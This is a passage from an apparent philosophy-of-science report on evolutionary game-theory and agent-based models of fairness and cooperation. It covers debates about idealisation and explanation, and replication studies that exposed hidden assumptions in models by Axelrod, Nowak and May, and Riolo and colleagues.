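The work on dividing a cake has examples of each. The replicator equation assumes an infinite population because this makes the mathematics easy, and Alexander and Skyrms's grid model later dropped that assumption, as should be possible with a Galilean idealisation. Leaving out conversation is minimalist if the modeller believes that equal division would arise with or without it. Jason Alexander's 2007 book, *The Structural Evolution of Morality*, uses many models at once. As Veit describes it, the book studies cooperation, trust, fairness and retribution, each in five kinds of population, making twenty models. In one kind of population anybody can meet anybody, and in another people meet only their neighbours. Both cannot be true of the same village,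 but together the models support Alexander's claim that population structure matters a great deal.

Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each type of idealisation has its own justification. A modeller who assumed an infinite population for convenience should be able to say what happens in a finite one. A modeller who left out conversation as irrelevant should give some evidence that it is irrelevant, and adding more agents would not provide that evidence.

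Philosophers disagree about how far a modeller must go in undoing an idealisation. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* attributes to Ernan McMullin the traditional view that a model gives a full explanation only if scientists could, at least in principle, correct its falsehoods. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think philosophers have made this standard too idealised. Drawing on physics, they argue that comparisons which fall short of full correction can also justify a model. The grid model offers a comparison of this limited sort, since it has a finite population but keeps the referee and the identical players. Walmsley (2018), in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objects that Weisberg's minimalist category is too minimal and that his multiple-models category misdescribes an important way in which scientists now combine models.

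### Which moral questions the usual idealisations exclude

A handful of idealisations recur in models of moral agency, and each one excludes certain questions from the start.

| Idealisation | Example | Moral question out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The author fixes the payoffs | Mutual cooperation is worth 3 points each | What is worth having, and whether one scale can measure it |
| The menu of actions is fixed | Cooperate or defect | Whether a decent person would have looked for another way out |
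| Agents have no language | Tit-for-tat retaliates without explanation | When people should promise, apologise, forgive or give reasons |
| Agents have no inner conflict | One number ranks every option | Temptation, weakness of will, and regret after a right choice |
| Nobody disagrees about what is right | The author labels "demand half" as fair | How people with rival views of fairness should live together |
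| The players are alike | The cake is a windfall and both want it equally | Whether need, effort or ownership justifies a larger share |

The negative judgement in the row on inner conflict applies even to the agent that Tennant and colleagues built, which is rewarded for both equality and kindness. The program adds the two rewards together, and the total doesn't show whether they conflicted. Suppose a woman breaks a promise to meet a friend because she is driving an injured stranger to hospital. She was right to break it, but she still owes her friend an apology. A total that favours driving to the hospital doesn't record the broken promise, which is the reason she owes the apology.

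The models have a similar limit with moral disagreement. Agents with different moral rewards meet in the mixed populations, but none can persuade another or discover that it was wrong, so their differences are like people's different tastes in food.

Levy focuses on the assumption that the players are alike. He doubts that an evolutionary model would still lead to anything like equal splitting if it took account of need, contribution or what people will do with their share. So even a complete explanation of why laboratory subjects split a windfall equally might not extend to wages or inheritance.

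Leaving a question out of a model is a defect only if the modeller claims to answer it. Tit-for-tat, for example, does not include apology, which hardly matters to a biologist using it to study fish but matters a good deal to a philosopher using it to explain forgiveness.

### Can a model explain without resembling its target?

According to a common view, an idealised model explains a phenomenon if it correctly describes the causes that make a difference to it and distorts only what is irrelevant. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* gives the example of models that describe the role of natural selection correctly but idealise migration or random drift.

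Robert Batterman and Collin Rice rejected this view in a 2014 paper on what they called minimal model explanations. One of their cases was a crude model of a fluid, in which particles hop between the points of a regular grid and collide according to simple rules. Real molecules don't move this way, but on a large scale the model flows as real fluids do. Batterman and Rice argued that the model is explanatory because physicists can show that small details don't affect the large-scale behaviour of a whole class of systems, including the model and many real fluids, and not because of the features it shares with water or air. *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* (2022) also argues that, in physics, an idealisation can help explain something without being "harmless".

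Marc Lange replied in 2015 with two objections that bear on models of morality. The first is that explanation normally runs in one direction. If a model explains a fluid's behaviour because both belong to the same class, then the fluid should explain the model's behaviour equally well, and one fluid should explain another, which seems wrong. The second is that the account risks becoming the view it was meant to replace, that a model explains by sharing features with its target. Something has to put the model and the fluid in the same class, such as the fact that both conserve momentum, and this is a feature they share.

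Roberto Fumagalli, also in 2015, denied that people can learn anything about the world from minimal models, meaning models that nobody has shown to resemble a real target in any way. He complained that people who think we can learn from these models do not identify the features that would justify doing so. If I have no reason to think that a program resembles my society, its output gives me no reason to change my mind about it.

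Fumagalli's conclusion seems too strong for claims that something is impossible, because a single counterexample can refute them. But Batterman and Rice's argument does little to support models of fairness, because it requires showing that the omitted details are irrelevant. The choice between the two copying rules in the grid model does appear to be irrelevant to equal division, but fixed neighbours, the choice of partners and visible groups can all change the outcome. Nobody has shown that real societies and these models belong to one class whose members all end up sharing equally, and the results so far suggest that they don't.

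### What cooperation simulations prove

Philosophers call an account a how-possibly explanation if it shows that a mechanism could produce a phenomenon, without showing that it did. "Could" is ambiguous, however. Arnold (2013), in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, distinguishes three claims:

- A result is a logical possibility if it follows from the assumptions in the program.
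- It is a real possibility if the same mechanism could produce it under conditions that exist in the world.
- The mechanism is the actual cause if it did produce the case in question.

Arnold argues that Axelrod's simulations prove only logical possibilities. Part of his evidence is that small changes to the set-up overturn Axelrod's general advice, which was to cooperate first, not envy the other player, punish defection and forgive afterwards. Bernd Lahno wrote a strategy called Envy that defects at least as often as its opponent. It usually does about as well as tit-for-tat and copes better with random disturbances.

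Forgiving programs do no better in another test. Axelrod's entrants chose which programs to submit, so the field was more or less arbitrary. Including every program that needs at most two internal states to choose its moves avoids this. There are 26, of which two always make the same move and 24 can switch. When all 26 compete in an evolving population, the winner is Grim, which cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects.

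Cooperation does not always depend on forcing players to stay together. In a simulation by Rudolf Schüßler, either player can leave at any time. Cheats who exploit a partner and leave still gain little, because honest players tend to stay in their partnerships, so cheats looking for a new partner mostly meet other cheats.

When a model's result depends on its details, it can explain a real case only if those details match, and matching them has proved very hard. The standard biological example is Manfred Milinski's 1987 experiment on sticklebacks. When a predator approaches, one or two fish often leave the shoal to inspect it. Milinski used a mirror to make a fish appear to have a companion, and the fish stopped advancing when the companion seemed to hang back. He concluded that the fish were playing something like tit-for-tat. But a fish may advance alongside a companion simply because two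 fish are less likely to be eaten than one. After ten years of debate, Milinski and Parker decided that the data could not show whether the behaviour was cooperative at all.

Arnold treats Axelrod's example of trench warfare in the same way. The historian Tony Ashworth had traced the informal truces to many causes, including the wish to survive, sympathy with the men opposite, bad weather and shared routines such as breakfast. Truces held in only about a third of cases, and they did not arise where elite troops were stationed. A modeller can fit this last fact by giving elite soldiers different payoffs, but the model then adds nothing to the ordinary guess that elite soldiers obey orders. Arnold (2015) reports in *How Models Fail* that after more than thirty years, repeated Prisoner's Dilemma models had practically no successful empirical applications.

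Arnold does not conclude that purely theoretical simulations are always useless. In the 2013 paper, he thinks one is worth having if it meets any of three conditions:

- It reveals something surprising. Axelrod's result did not, in Arnold's view, because game theorists had known since the 1950s that cooperation can be stable in a repeated game.
- It supplies the missing piece of a best explanation. Gregor Mendel found green and yellow peas in a ratio of 3 to 1 and devised a mechanism of inheritance that would produce it. He could not observe the mechanism, but no rival explained the ratios as well. Cooperation usually has several plausible explanations.
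- It describes a real possibility that researchers can trace in the world.

Arnold's example of a traceable mechanism is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Red and green agents live on a board, and each moves if too few of its neighbours share its colour. Even if agents are content with 30% of their own colour, and so would accept living in a minority, the board becomes highly segregated. Arnold considers this a real possibility only if researchers can find the model's starting conditions in the world, including its parameter values, and have reason to think its unrealistic assumptions do not affect the result much. Researchers can ask people how many neighbours of their own group they want, but nobody knows how to measure the number of points a soldier gets from a morning without fighting.

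### In defence of modelling

Arnold had attacked such models more fiercely in a 2008 book. Veit calls that criticism naive and cites a harsh review by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who found the book's arguments unconvincing. Zollman also pointed out that the models have directly inspired experiments on human cooperation. A model that inspires an experiment is useful even if it explains nothing by itself.

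Veit's own defence relies on the economist Robert Sugden's idea that a model is a "credible world", an imaginary place that could be real given what we know about causes. Sugden sets out the step from such a world to ours as an argument:

1. In the model world, F causes R.
2. F operates in the real world.
3. R occurs in the real world.
4. Therefore, there is reason to believe that F causes R in the real world.

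For equal division, F might be imitation of successful neighbours and R the norm of equal shares. The argument is inductive, so its premises can be true and its conclusion false. How strongly the premises support the conclusion depends on what else could cause R. For example, even if sticklebacks can reciprocate and do advance in pairs, safety in numbers would explain the pairs just as well. Sugden's argument has no premise that rules out other explanations, so a modeller who wants the conclusion to be well supported has to add one.

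Veit would accept much of this. He holds that explanations come in degrees, from the myth about the origin of justice in Plato's *Protagoras*, through David Hume's informal account, to formal models, and that each step fills some gaps. He thinks no single model has to be complete, and that demanding a complete explanation only blocks this gradual progress.

Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman defended simulation on other grounds in 2021, as a method of philosophy. They argued that philosophers should use simulations for many of the same reasons as thought experiments, and that simulations serve some of these purposes better. When Thomas Hobbes imagined life without a government, he had to judge for himself what people would do. A programmer has to specify what each agent does, and the computer then works out the consequences, including unwelcome ones. On this view, proving that something is logically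 possible is worthwhile in itself. Skyrms's model, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that equal division could never spread among agents who do not care about fairness.

Arnold and the defenders of idealised models disagree less than their language suggests. Arnold objects to general conclusions about how cooperation evolved, and neither a thought experiment nor a credible world supports those without further evidence. The defenders are right that other kinds of results are also worth having.

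### Do people copy what succeeds?

Levy's criticism is more specific than Arnold's and harder to answer. In nearly all of these models, people change their behaviour by adopting behaviour that has earned someone more points. Levy calls this success learning and contrasts it with two other ways people pick up norms. In source learning, they follow particular individuals, such as parents, teachers or elders, whether or not those individuals prosper. In frequency-based learning, they do what most people around them do.

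The outcome can depend heavily on whom people copy, as an invented example shows. Suppose 45% of a population demand a third of the cake, 35% demand half and 20% demand two thirds, and the agents meet at random. Those who demand half get 0.40 of a cake on average, compared with 0.33 for those who demand a third and 0.30 for those who demand two thirds. If people copy whoever does best, the demand for half spreads until everyone makes it. If they copy the most common demand instead, everyone ends up asking for a third, and a third of the cake is wasted at every meeting. Someone who then asked for half would do better than everyone else, but nobody would copy them. If people copy their elders, the result depends on what the elders ask for.

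A modeller could defend the assumption of success learning with evidence that people acquire their morals this way. Levy thinks the evidence favours other kinds of learning, because many psychologists regard parental guidance as the key to how children learn norms, and anthropologists find that members of traditional communities watch their elders more closely than they watch other people. A modeller could instead show that equal division also emerges under these other kinds of learning. In 2011, Levy knew of no such study and doubted that one would succeed. Alexander had tried several learning rules, but those Levy describes are all versions of success learning.

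Levy distinguishes two kinds of progress. Researchers make target-oriented progress when they add causes that matter in the real case, or find out that a cause doesn't matter. They make internal progress when they work out the original picture in more detail. If people do not learn morals by copying success, replacing a correlation parameter with a grid of neighbours is only internal progress, even though it feels like an advance towards reality because the grid is more concrete. Levy suspects that modellers have mistaken internal progress for target-oriented progress.

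Veit replies that modellers do take account of real causes and that evidence can correct their models. He cites work by Alexander Rosenberg and Stefan Linquist on the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating brings the highest payoff, but only if the partner cooperates too. Evidence suggests that early humans got less from hunting large animals than from gathering, so the game's payoffs would not fit the common view that they learned to cooperate through such hunting. Rosenberg and Linquist instead propose shared child care, which has the right payoffs. Here evidence does improve the model, but it changes only what the payoffs stand for. The agents still adopt whatever behaviour brings higher payoffs, which is the assumption Levy questions.

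### Cooperation without morality

Even if a modeller could show that people learned to share by copying success, this might explain only sharing, not morality. Levy mentions the problem in a footnote but sets it aside, charitably assuming that whatever the models explain is closely connected with morality. Other critics have pressed the problem, and Mikhail Volkov sets out their arguments and tries to answer them in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*.

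Justin D'Arms and Philip Kitcher argue that modellers seldom define "morality" or "justice", so nobody can tell whether they have explained either. If morality is only helping others to one's own detriment, then bees are moral. The human practice also includes guilt, blame and punishment, which the models leave out. D'Arms adds that the models make guilt look superfluous, because an agent that demands too much can learn to demand less just by noticing that it is losing points.

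Alexander went further and concluded that no evolutionary game model could close this gap. A modeller can add a strategy labelled "punish", but the model will fit equally well if the population only acts as if it were punishing. Volkov illustrates this with an imagined world that has no morality, although its people behave as moral people do. They recite their rules every morning, including one for punishing unfair sharers, but follow them solely because doing so benefits them.

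Volkov responds by choosing a definition of morality and modelling that. He adopts emotionism, the view that moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions, and combines it with a functional account of emotions common in psychology. On this account, an emotion has a trigger and a tendency to act. Unfair treatment triggers anger, which inclines a person to correct the offender even at some cost. One's own wrongdoing triggers guilt, which inclines a person to make amends. People count as moral in this sense if such mechanisms influence their choices, even when other influences outweigh them. For example, citizens forced by a dictatorship to inform on their neighbours may feel terrible guilt, which a model of their actions alone would miss.

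As a proof of concept, Volkov simulated a network of 200 agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the opening example of the first section. Ordinary agents get the usual points and imitate successful agents. Emotional agents lose extra points when a partner defects on them, and may then punish the partner. Punishing carries a penalty for the punisher but also a gain that represents the satisfaction of revenge. Emotional agents start defecting only if the benefit exceeds a threshold. Less often, agents can also change type, depending on which type is doing better among their neighbours.

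If an angry partner punishes with probability *p*, and punishment takes δ points from the offender, then defection leaves the offender worse off on average once *p* × δ is greater than the one point gained by defecting. If anger leads to punishment half the time, the punishment must therefore take more than 2 points. Some of Volkov's simulations settled into stable mixtures of emotional agents who cooperate and emotional agents who defect. He defines a population as completely moral if every member has the emotional mechanism, so these mixed populations qualify, while a population in which everyone cooperates does not if some members lack the mechanism.

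This answers D'Arms's complaint about the missing definition. Even a reader who rejects emotionism now knows what the model is supposed to explain. This also shifts attention from what agents do to what motivates them, which earlier models of this kind did not represent.

It is less convincing as a reply to Alexander. Volkov argues that the anger mechanism corresponds to nothing if the model is read as being about behaviour alone, but it could correspond to a bounty. An enforcer who is paid for every reprisal, bears some expense and harms the offender has the same pattern of gains and losses, without any anger. Volkov expects such readings to become strained as the mechanisms grow more realistic. He concedes that his sketch is "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger, and that no model of this kind can explain what emotions feel like.

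Another difficulty is that agents change type by comparing payoffs, which appear to include the bonus for revenge, representing the satisfaction of punishing. If so, anger spreads partly because the modeller awards points for it. Satisfaction does not in itself help anyone survive or reproduce, so a biological explanation would have to show that angry people had more surviving children, or something equivalent.

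Levy questions whether people acquire their norms in the way the models assume, and Volkov leaves that question open. The ordinary agents still learn by copying successful strategies, and so do the emotional ones, though with some reluctance to defect. Volkov has answered the question that Levy set aside, and he says he leaves the empirical criticism for later work.

### Possibility, sufficiency and actual cause

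A single run of a model can show that an outcome is possible. In Skyrms's model, for example, equal division arises among agents who do not care about fairness. Claims of possibility are modest, but they need no data about real people, and philosophical arguments often depend on them.

Sufficiency takes more work to show, because the modeller has to state the conditions and show that the result reliably follows from them. *Agent-Based Modeling in Social Science, History, and Philosophy* (Klein, Marx and Fischbach 2018) describes a successful simulation as one that uncovers a set of conditions sufficient, in the model, to produce the pattern of interest. For the grid, these conditions include fixed neighbours, imitation of successful neighbours, a small cluster of agents who demand half, the referee and the identical players. The result shows only that the whole set is sufficient in the model,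 so it does not justify the claim that one condition, such as imitation, produces fairness. Nor does it show that the conditions are necessary, since fair division also won most runs with random pairing.

To claim an actual cause, researchers need evidence from outside the simulation that the conditions held in a particular society, that the mechanism operated there, and that rival explanations fit the facts less well. Each of Levy's three kinds of learning would leave a different pattern to look for. If people copied success, equal sharing should have spread outwards from groups that prospered by it. If they copied their elders, they should have shared as their elders did even where it left them worse off. If they conformed, equal sharing should have stayed wherever it was already common.

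Such evidence may never turn up for the first human societies because, as Veit observes, behaviour does not fossilise. Experiments can still test whether living people adopt a norm of sharing because they see it succeed. If they do, copying success is a plausible explanation of why early humans adopted the norm, but the experiments would not establish that it was the actual cause.

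## Hidden assumptions and how replication exposes them

Researchers need to know which mechanism produced a model's result before they can ask whether that mechanism also operates in the world. When a modeller leaves out conversation, the choice is deliberate and readers can judge it. But a program also contains many choices the author made only because the code would not run without them, such as what happens when two agents have the same score. A hidden assumption is a choice that affects the result but that the author does not state or does not realise matters. Researchers find hidden assumptions mainly by replication, which means obtaining a model's result again, especially by writing a new program from the published description.

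### Errors and artefacts

*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two ways modellers can misunderstand their own programs. An error occurs when a program differs from what its developer thinks it is. For example, the developer may intend every agent to take a turn but write a loop that skips some. Identifying an error requires knowing what the developer intended as well as what the code does.

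Galán and colleagues call an assumption "core" if the developer believes it is important to the model's purpose, and "accessory" if it is there only to make the model complete. An artefact is a significant result that comes from an accessory assumption the developer wrongly believed to be harmless, even though the program is exactly what the developer thinks it is. For example, suppose fair division spreads on a grid of squares and the modeller credits imitation. If fair division doesn't spread on a grid of hexagons, the result is an artefact of the square grid.

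Very small rounding errors can change a model's results. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, and on most machines 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero. Suppose a program removes any agent with less than zero food, and an agent with 0.6 units gives away 0.4 and eats 0.2. The agent should survive with exactly zero, but the program removes it. A modeller who assumed exact arithmetic could then wrongly report that generosity causes agents to starve.

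Galán and colleagues divide modelling into four roles, though one person often fills them all. A "thematician" describes the idea in words, a modeller turns it into formal rules, a computer scientist adapts the rules so a machine can run them, and a programmer writes the code. The modeller and the computer scientist both have to add details, so either can introduce an artefact. A published paper usually describes the modeller's version, while the results come from the code. Anyone who rebuilds the model from the paper has to supply the missing details and may choose different ones.

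### Rerunning the original code

The easiest check is to rerun the original program. This can confirm that the program produced the published numbers, but it repeats every hidden choice. For old models, even a rerun can be difficult. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, found that the code for Axelrod's first tournament of Prisoner's Dilemma programs is lost. For the second, the code for all 63 strategies is online, but the final program that ran the tournament has not survived. Comments in the tit-for-tat file show that Axelrod edited it in 1993, more than a decade after the tournament.

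Knight and colleagues made the old code run on modern machines and connected it to a current tournament library, so that the original strategies chose the moves. They had to reconstruct the rest of the tournament. Axelrod wrote that each pair of programs played five games with an average length of 151 moves, but he listed only four lengths: 63, 77, 151 and 308. Five games with that average total 755 moves, so the missing game must have had 156. The random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of "random" numbers, was also missing, so the researchers ran the tournament 25,000 times.

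Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's strategy, which behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra rules for escaping cycles of retaliation, won about 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament once, and another seed might well have produced a different winner. His general conclusion about successful strategies depends less on the seed, since the programs near the top in the reruns were still mostly cooperative, quick to respond to defection and forgiving.

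Most strategies kept their rank or moved by only a few places. The main exception near the top was a strategy by Danny Champion, which fell from second place to twelfth. Its code never sets a starting value for one variable, which is zero in the first match but can carry over its value from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected this before their main runs, so the bug cannot explain the lower rank. They suggest that Axelrod may have used a different version of the code, that an older compiler may have handled it differently, or that Champion was lucky in the original tournament. Nobody knows whether the bug affected the original results, because it would have had no effect if Axelrod had run each match separately.

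### Re-implementing a model and aligning two models

Re-implementing a model means writing a new program from the published description, which tests whether the description is complete enough to produce the result. *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (Axelrod, 2003) particularly emphasizes replicating other people's simulations.

*Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) compared two models that different people designed for different purposes. The paper called this alignment, or "docking", after the docking of dissimilar spacecraft. One model was Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Its agents are something like villages on a square grid. Each agent has five cultural attributes, and each attribute has one of fifteen values. The program picks an agent, one of its neighbours and an attribute. If the two agents have the same value for that attribute,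 the first copies the neighbour's value for an attribute on which they differ. Similar neighbours therefore become more similar, and neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. The other model was Sugarscape, a much larger program by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, in which agents also move, eat, trade, fight and reproduce.

The researchers switched off most of Sugarscape, gave it Axelrod's rule for copying culture and checked whether it gave his results. They had to decide what would count as the same result, and distinguished three standards:

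- Numerical identity means that both models give exactly the same numbers. Researchers cannot expect this when the models involve chance.
- Distributional equivalence means that over many runs, the two sets of results are statistically indistinguishable.
- Relational equivalence means that both models show the same relation between variables. In Axelrod's model, for example, the number of distinct cultural regions first rises and then falls as the grid gets larger, and a second model would meet this standard if it showed the same rise and fall.

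Axtell and colleagues aimed for distributional equivalence between Axelrod's model and a modified Sugarscape. In eleven of twelve comparisons, they could not distinguish the two. In the twelfth, on a grid of 20 by 20 agents, Axelrod's model ended with an average of 16.25 cultural regions and the modified Sugarscape with 9.23.

The cause was a difference the researchers had noticed and decided to ignore. Sugarscape shuffled the list of agents each round and gave every agent one turn, whereas Axelrod's program picked an agent at random for every turn. In a round of 400 random picks from 400 agents, about 37% of the agents get no turn, about 37% get one and about 26% get more than one. The researchers had expected most agents to get one turn per round. When they changed Sugarscape to pick agents at random, its average rose to 14.8 and they could no longer distinguish the models.

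The two teams found another discrepancy two months later, while preparing to write up the results. When two agents interacted in Axelrod's model, the active agent changed, but in Sugarscape its neighbour did. Agents at the edge have fewer neighbours, so under Sugarscape's rule not every agent had the same chance of changing. The description of Axelrod's model had also left several questions open, which the teams resolved at a meeting. These problems arose even though the model was very simple and its author was helping. The work took about 60 hours, not counting writing the paper.

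They acknowledge that their statistical test has a weakness, because failing to find a difference is not good evidence that two models are the same, and fewer runs make that result more likely. They suggest reversing the test in future, so that researchers must reject the claim that the models differ by more than a chosen amount.

### Who moves first

The order in which agents act can also decide whether they cooperate. Suppose agents A and B each copy the other's last move, and start with A cooperating and B defecting.

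| | Update together | Take turns, A first | Take turns, B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A cooperates, B defects | A cooperates, B defects | A cooperates, B defects |
| After one step | A defects, B cooperates | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| After two steps | A cooperates, B defects | Both defect | Both cooperate |

Two agents who copy each other's last move, and who start with different moves, swap moves forever if they update together. If they take turns, they agree after one step, and whoever goes first determines which move they agree on. With the payoffs from the first game in this report's opening section, swapping earns each agent an average of 2.5 points per round, while agents who take turns end up with 2 or 3 points each per round. A modeller who saw only one of these versions might conclude that copying causes endless feuding, lasting peace or general mistrust.

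This problem led to a well-known dispute about cooperation on grids. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May published a model in which every agent on a square grid either always cooperates or always defects. Each agent plays with its eight neighbours and with itself. Two cooperators get 1 point each, a defector gets *b* points from a cooperator, and every other outcome scores 0. All agents then simultaneously switch to the strategy of the highest scorer among themselves and their own neighbours. The agents have no memory, so they cannot reciprocate. Even so, when *b* was between 1.8 and 2, cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in constantly changing patterns, with about 32% of agents cooperating on average.

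Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in 1993 that nothing in society makes everyone update at the same instant. When they reran the model with agents updating one at a time, defectors took over the whole grid.

The scores along a border between cooperators and defectors may explain why. The following arithmetic, which is not from either paper, assumes that *b* is 1.9 and that the program recalculates scores after every change.

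1. On a long straight border, each defector faces three cooperators and earns 3 × 1.9 = 5.7. Each cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and also plays itself, so it earns 6.
2. If everyone updates together, the whole front row of defectors switches to cooperation, and the cooperators gain a row.
3. If agents update one at a time, the first defector to switch is left with defectors on both sides. Each of these now faces four cooperators and earns 7.6, while the best cooperator nearby earns 7. At its next turn, the agent switches back.
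4. At the corner of a block of defectors, a defector faces five cooperators and earns 9.5. No cooperator can earn more than 9, so defectors advance at corners under either rule.

When agents update one at a time, defectors therefore gain ground at the corners and no longer lose it along the straight edges.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that the takeover depended on the value of *b* that Huberman and Glance had chosen. For a range of lower values, cooperators survived even when agents updated one at a time. The payoffs are consistent with this. If *b* is below 1.75, the defectors on either side of the switched agent earn less than 7, so it keeps cooperating and they switch to cooperating too. If *b* is below 1.8, a defector at a corner earns less than 9, so a neighbouring cooperator does not copy it if that neighbour is also next to a cooperator surrounded entirely by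 cooperators. Nowak and his colleagues also reported that cooperators and defectors coexisted when agents were arranged irregularly and when chance influenced which strategy an agent adopted.

Huberman and Glance were right that the survival of cooperators at high values of *b* depended on simultaneous updating. Nowak and his colleagues were right that fixed neighbours can keep cooperation going without memory, whether or not updating is simultaneous. Which updating rule is more realistic depends on what is being modelled. Simultaneous updating may suit insects that all breed in the same season, but people in a village don't all reconsider their behaviour at the same moment.

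### The norms and metanorms games

Everyone in the grid dispute knew about the assumption and disagreed about its importance, but re-implementation can also reveal assumptions that nobody had discussed. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galán and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt two models from Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), in which agents can punish those who defect.

In the norms game, each of 20 agents gets one chance to defect in every round. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each chance has a random probability of being seen, and the agent defects if its "boldness" is higher than this probability. Any agent that sees the defection may punish it, with a probability equal to its own "vengefulness". Punishment takes 9 points from the offender and 2 from the punisher. After four rounds, the agents reproduce. Those scoring at least one standard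 deviation above the average have two offspring, those scoring at least one standard deviation below it have none, and the rest have one. Mutations occasionally change an agent's boldness or vengefulness.

Axelrod ran this model five times for 100 generations. The runs ended in three different ways, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. He then added metanorms, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. The payoff losses are the same as before, and an agent's vengefulness determines how likely it is to punish in either case. The norm became established in all five runs with metanorms, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

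Galán and Izquierdo ran each model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm almost always collapses in the first game. In the metanorms game, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run. They also showed mathematically that the starting conditions don't affect the share of time the model spends in each state in the long run, because mutation can turn any population into any other in a single generation.

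The norm collapses because it deters defection so well. An agent that defects gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. If everyone always punishes and the probability of being seen is *S*, the defector can expect to lose 19 × 9 × *S* = 171*S* points in punishment, while each of the others loses an average of 2*S* by punishing it. Defecting therefore puts an agent ahead only if 169*S* is less than 4, so *S* must be below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Galán and Izquierdo found a stable state in which boldness is exactly 4/169.

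With so little boldness, agents hardly ever defect. There is then almost nothing to punish, so forgiving agents score about as well as vengeful ones, and the population's vengefulness can drift by chance. If it is low when a bolder agent appears and defects, few agents punish the defector or those who let the defection pass, and boldness spreads.

Galán and Izquierdo also changed parts of the metanorms game to see how much the result depended on them. Most of these runs lasted 200,000 generations.

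| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | Norm collapses much sooner |
| Punishing non-punishers costs both sides a tenth as much | Norm collapses quickly |
| Defection brings 10 points instead of 3 | Norm is established in almost all runs |
| Agents reproduce by winning comparisons between random pairs | Norm collapses quickly and hardly ever recovers |

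The reduced penalties are arguably more realistic. In Axelrod's version, an agent can lose up to 171 points in a round for defecting, but up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. People may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they rarely grumble as much at colleagues who didn't complain about the lateness.

Surprisingly, a greater temptation to defect protects the norm. It raises the best level of boldness to 11/169, or about 6.5%, so agents also defect when they are somewhat more likely to be seen. Those who fail to punish are then more likely to be caught, which keeps vengefulness high.

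The replication exposed the assumption that 100 generations were enough to show where the population would settle. It also showed that Axelrod's conclusion depended on how severe the penalties were and how agents reproduced. Galán and Izquierdo stress that they are not criticizing Axelrod, who could not have done so many long runs with the computers of 1986.

Galán and Izquierdo's own long-run result also depends on a detail that Axelrod left unclear. If all agents have the same score, the standard deviation is zero, so every agent is both at least one standard deviation above the average and at least one below it. They gave every agent two offspring in this case and then removed half of the offspring at random. They note that a different choice can change the long-term results significantly. Equal scores are common once the norm is established, because nobody defects. If each agent had one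 offspring instead, only mutation could change the population's vengefulness during these periods, and the chance drift that undermines the norm would be much weaker.

It is also unclear how much real time a generation represents. If it is a week in which people imitate each other, a million generations are about 19,000 years, and a norm that lasts a few thousand generations, or several decades, would be a success by human standards. Galán and Izquierdo reply that the model does not specify a generation's length in real time, and that the claim that metanorms prevent collapse, rather than delay it, is about the long run.

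### Helping those with similar tags

In 2001, Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Axelrod published a model in which agents help others who resemble them. Each of the 100 agents has a tolerance and a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1. In each generation, an agent meets a few others at random and helps those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. The helper loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1. The model then compares each agent's score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer gets an offspring. Some offspring receive a new random tag or a slightly different tolerance. With three meetings per agent, agents helped in 73.6% of meetings. Riolo and his colleagues concluded that helping those with similar tags can establish cooperation without reciprocity.

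In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) each wrote a new program for this model, using different programming languages. Their results matched each other and most of the published figures. But when agents had only two meetings per generation, they helped in 42.6% of meetings, compared with 4.3% in the original.

The published description said that the higher scorer gets the offspring, but not what happens in a tie. Edmonds and Hales had broken ties at random. When they instead gave every tie to the agent whose turn it was, the rate of helping fell to 4.4%, very close to the published figure. Ties are common when agents rarely help, because most then score zero. A similar gap appeared earlier with the norm-following learner, whose move against a defector depended on how the program broke ties.

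Having matched the original, Edmonds and Hales could test what made it work. The table gives the percentage of meetings in which agents helped.

| Version of the model | Two meetings | Three meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| Random winner in a tie | 42.6 | 73.7 |
| Current agent wins a tie | 4.4 | 73.7 |
| Agents help only if the tag difference is strictly less than their tolerance | 0.0 | 0.0 |
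| Tolerance fixed at zero, random winner in a tie | 65.4 | 75.3 |
| Tolerance fixed at zero, current agent wins a tie | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Slight random changes to copied tags, random winner in a tie | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Helping disappeared entirely when the rule was changed so that agents helped others whose tags differed from their own by "less than" their tolerance, instead of "no more than" their tolerance. Under the original rule, even an agent with zero tolerance has to help others with exactly the same tag. Offspring usually inherit their parent's tag unchanged, so successful agents produce groups of identical agents that must help each other. Under the stricter rule, an agent with zero tolerance helps nobody. Such agents give up nothing but still receive help from others, so they spread until all helping stops.

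Edmonds and Hales found that almost no help went to agents with a different tag. Helping also nearly disappeared when offspring's tags varied slightly, though this should matter little if agents help others whose tags are merely similar. They therefore restated the finding much more narrowly: cooperation can arise without reciprocity if agents with identical tags must help each other and can copy themselves exactly. The name "tolerance" is also misleading, because the number it refers to can be zero without reducing help.

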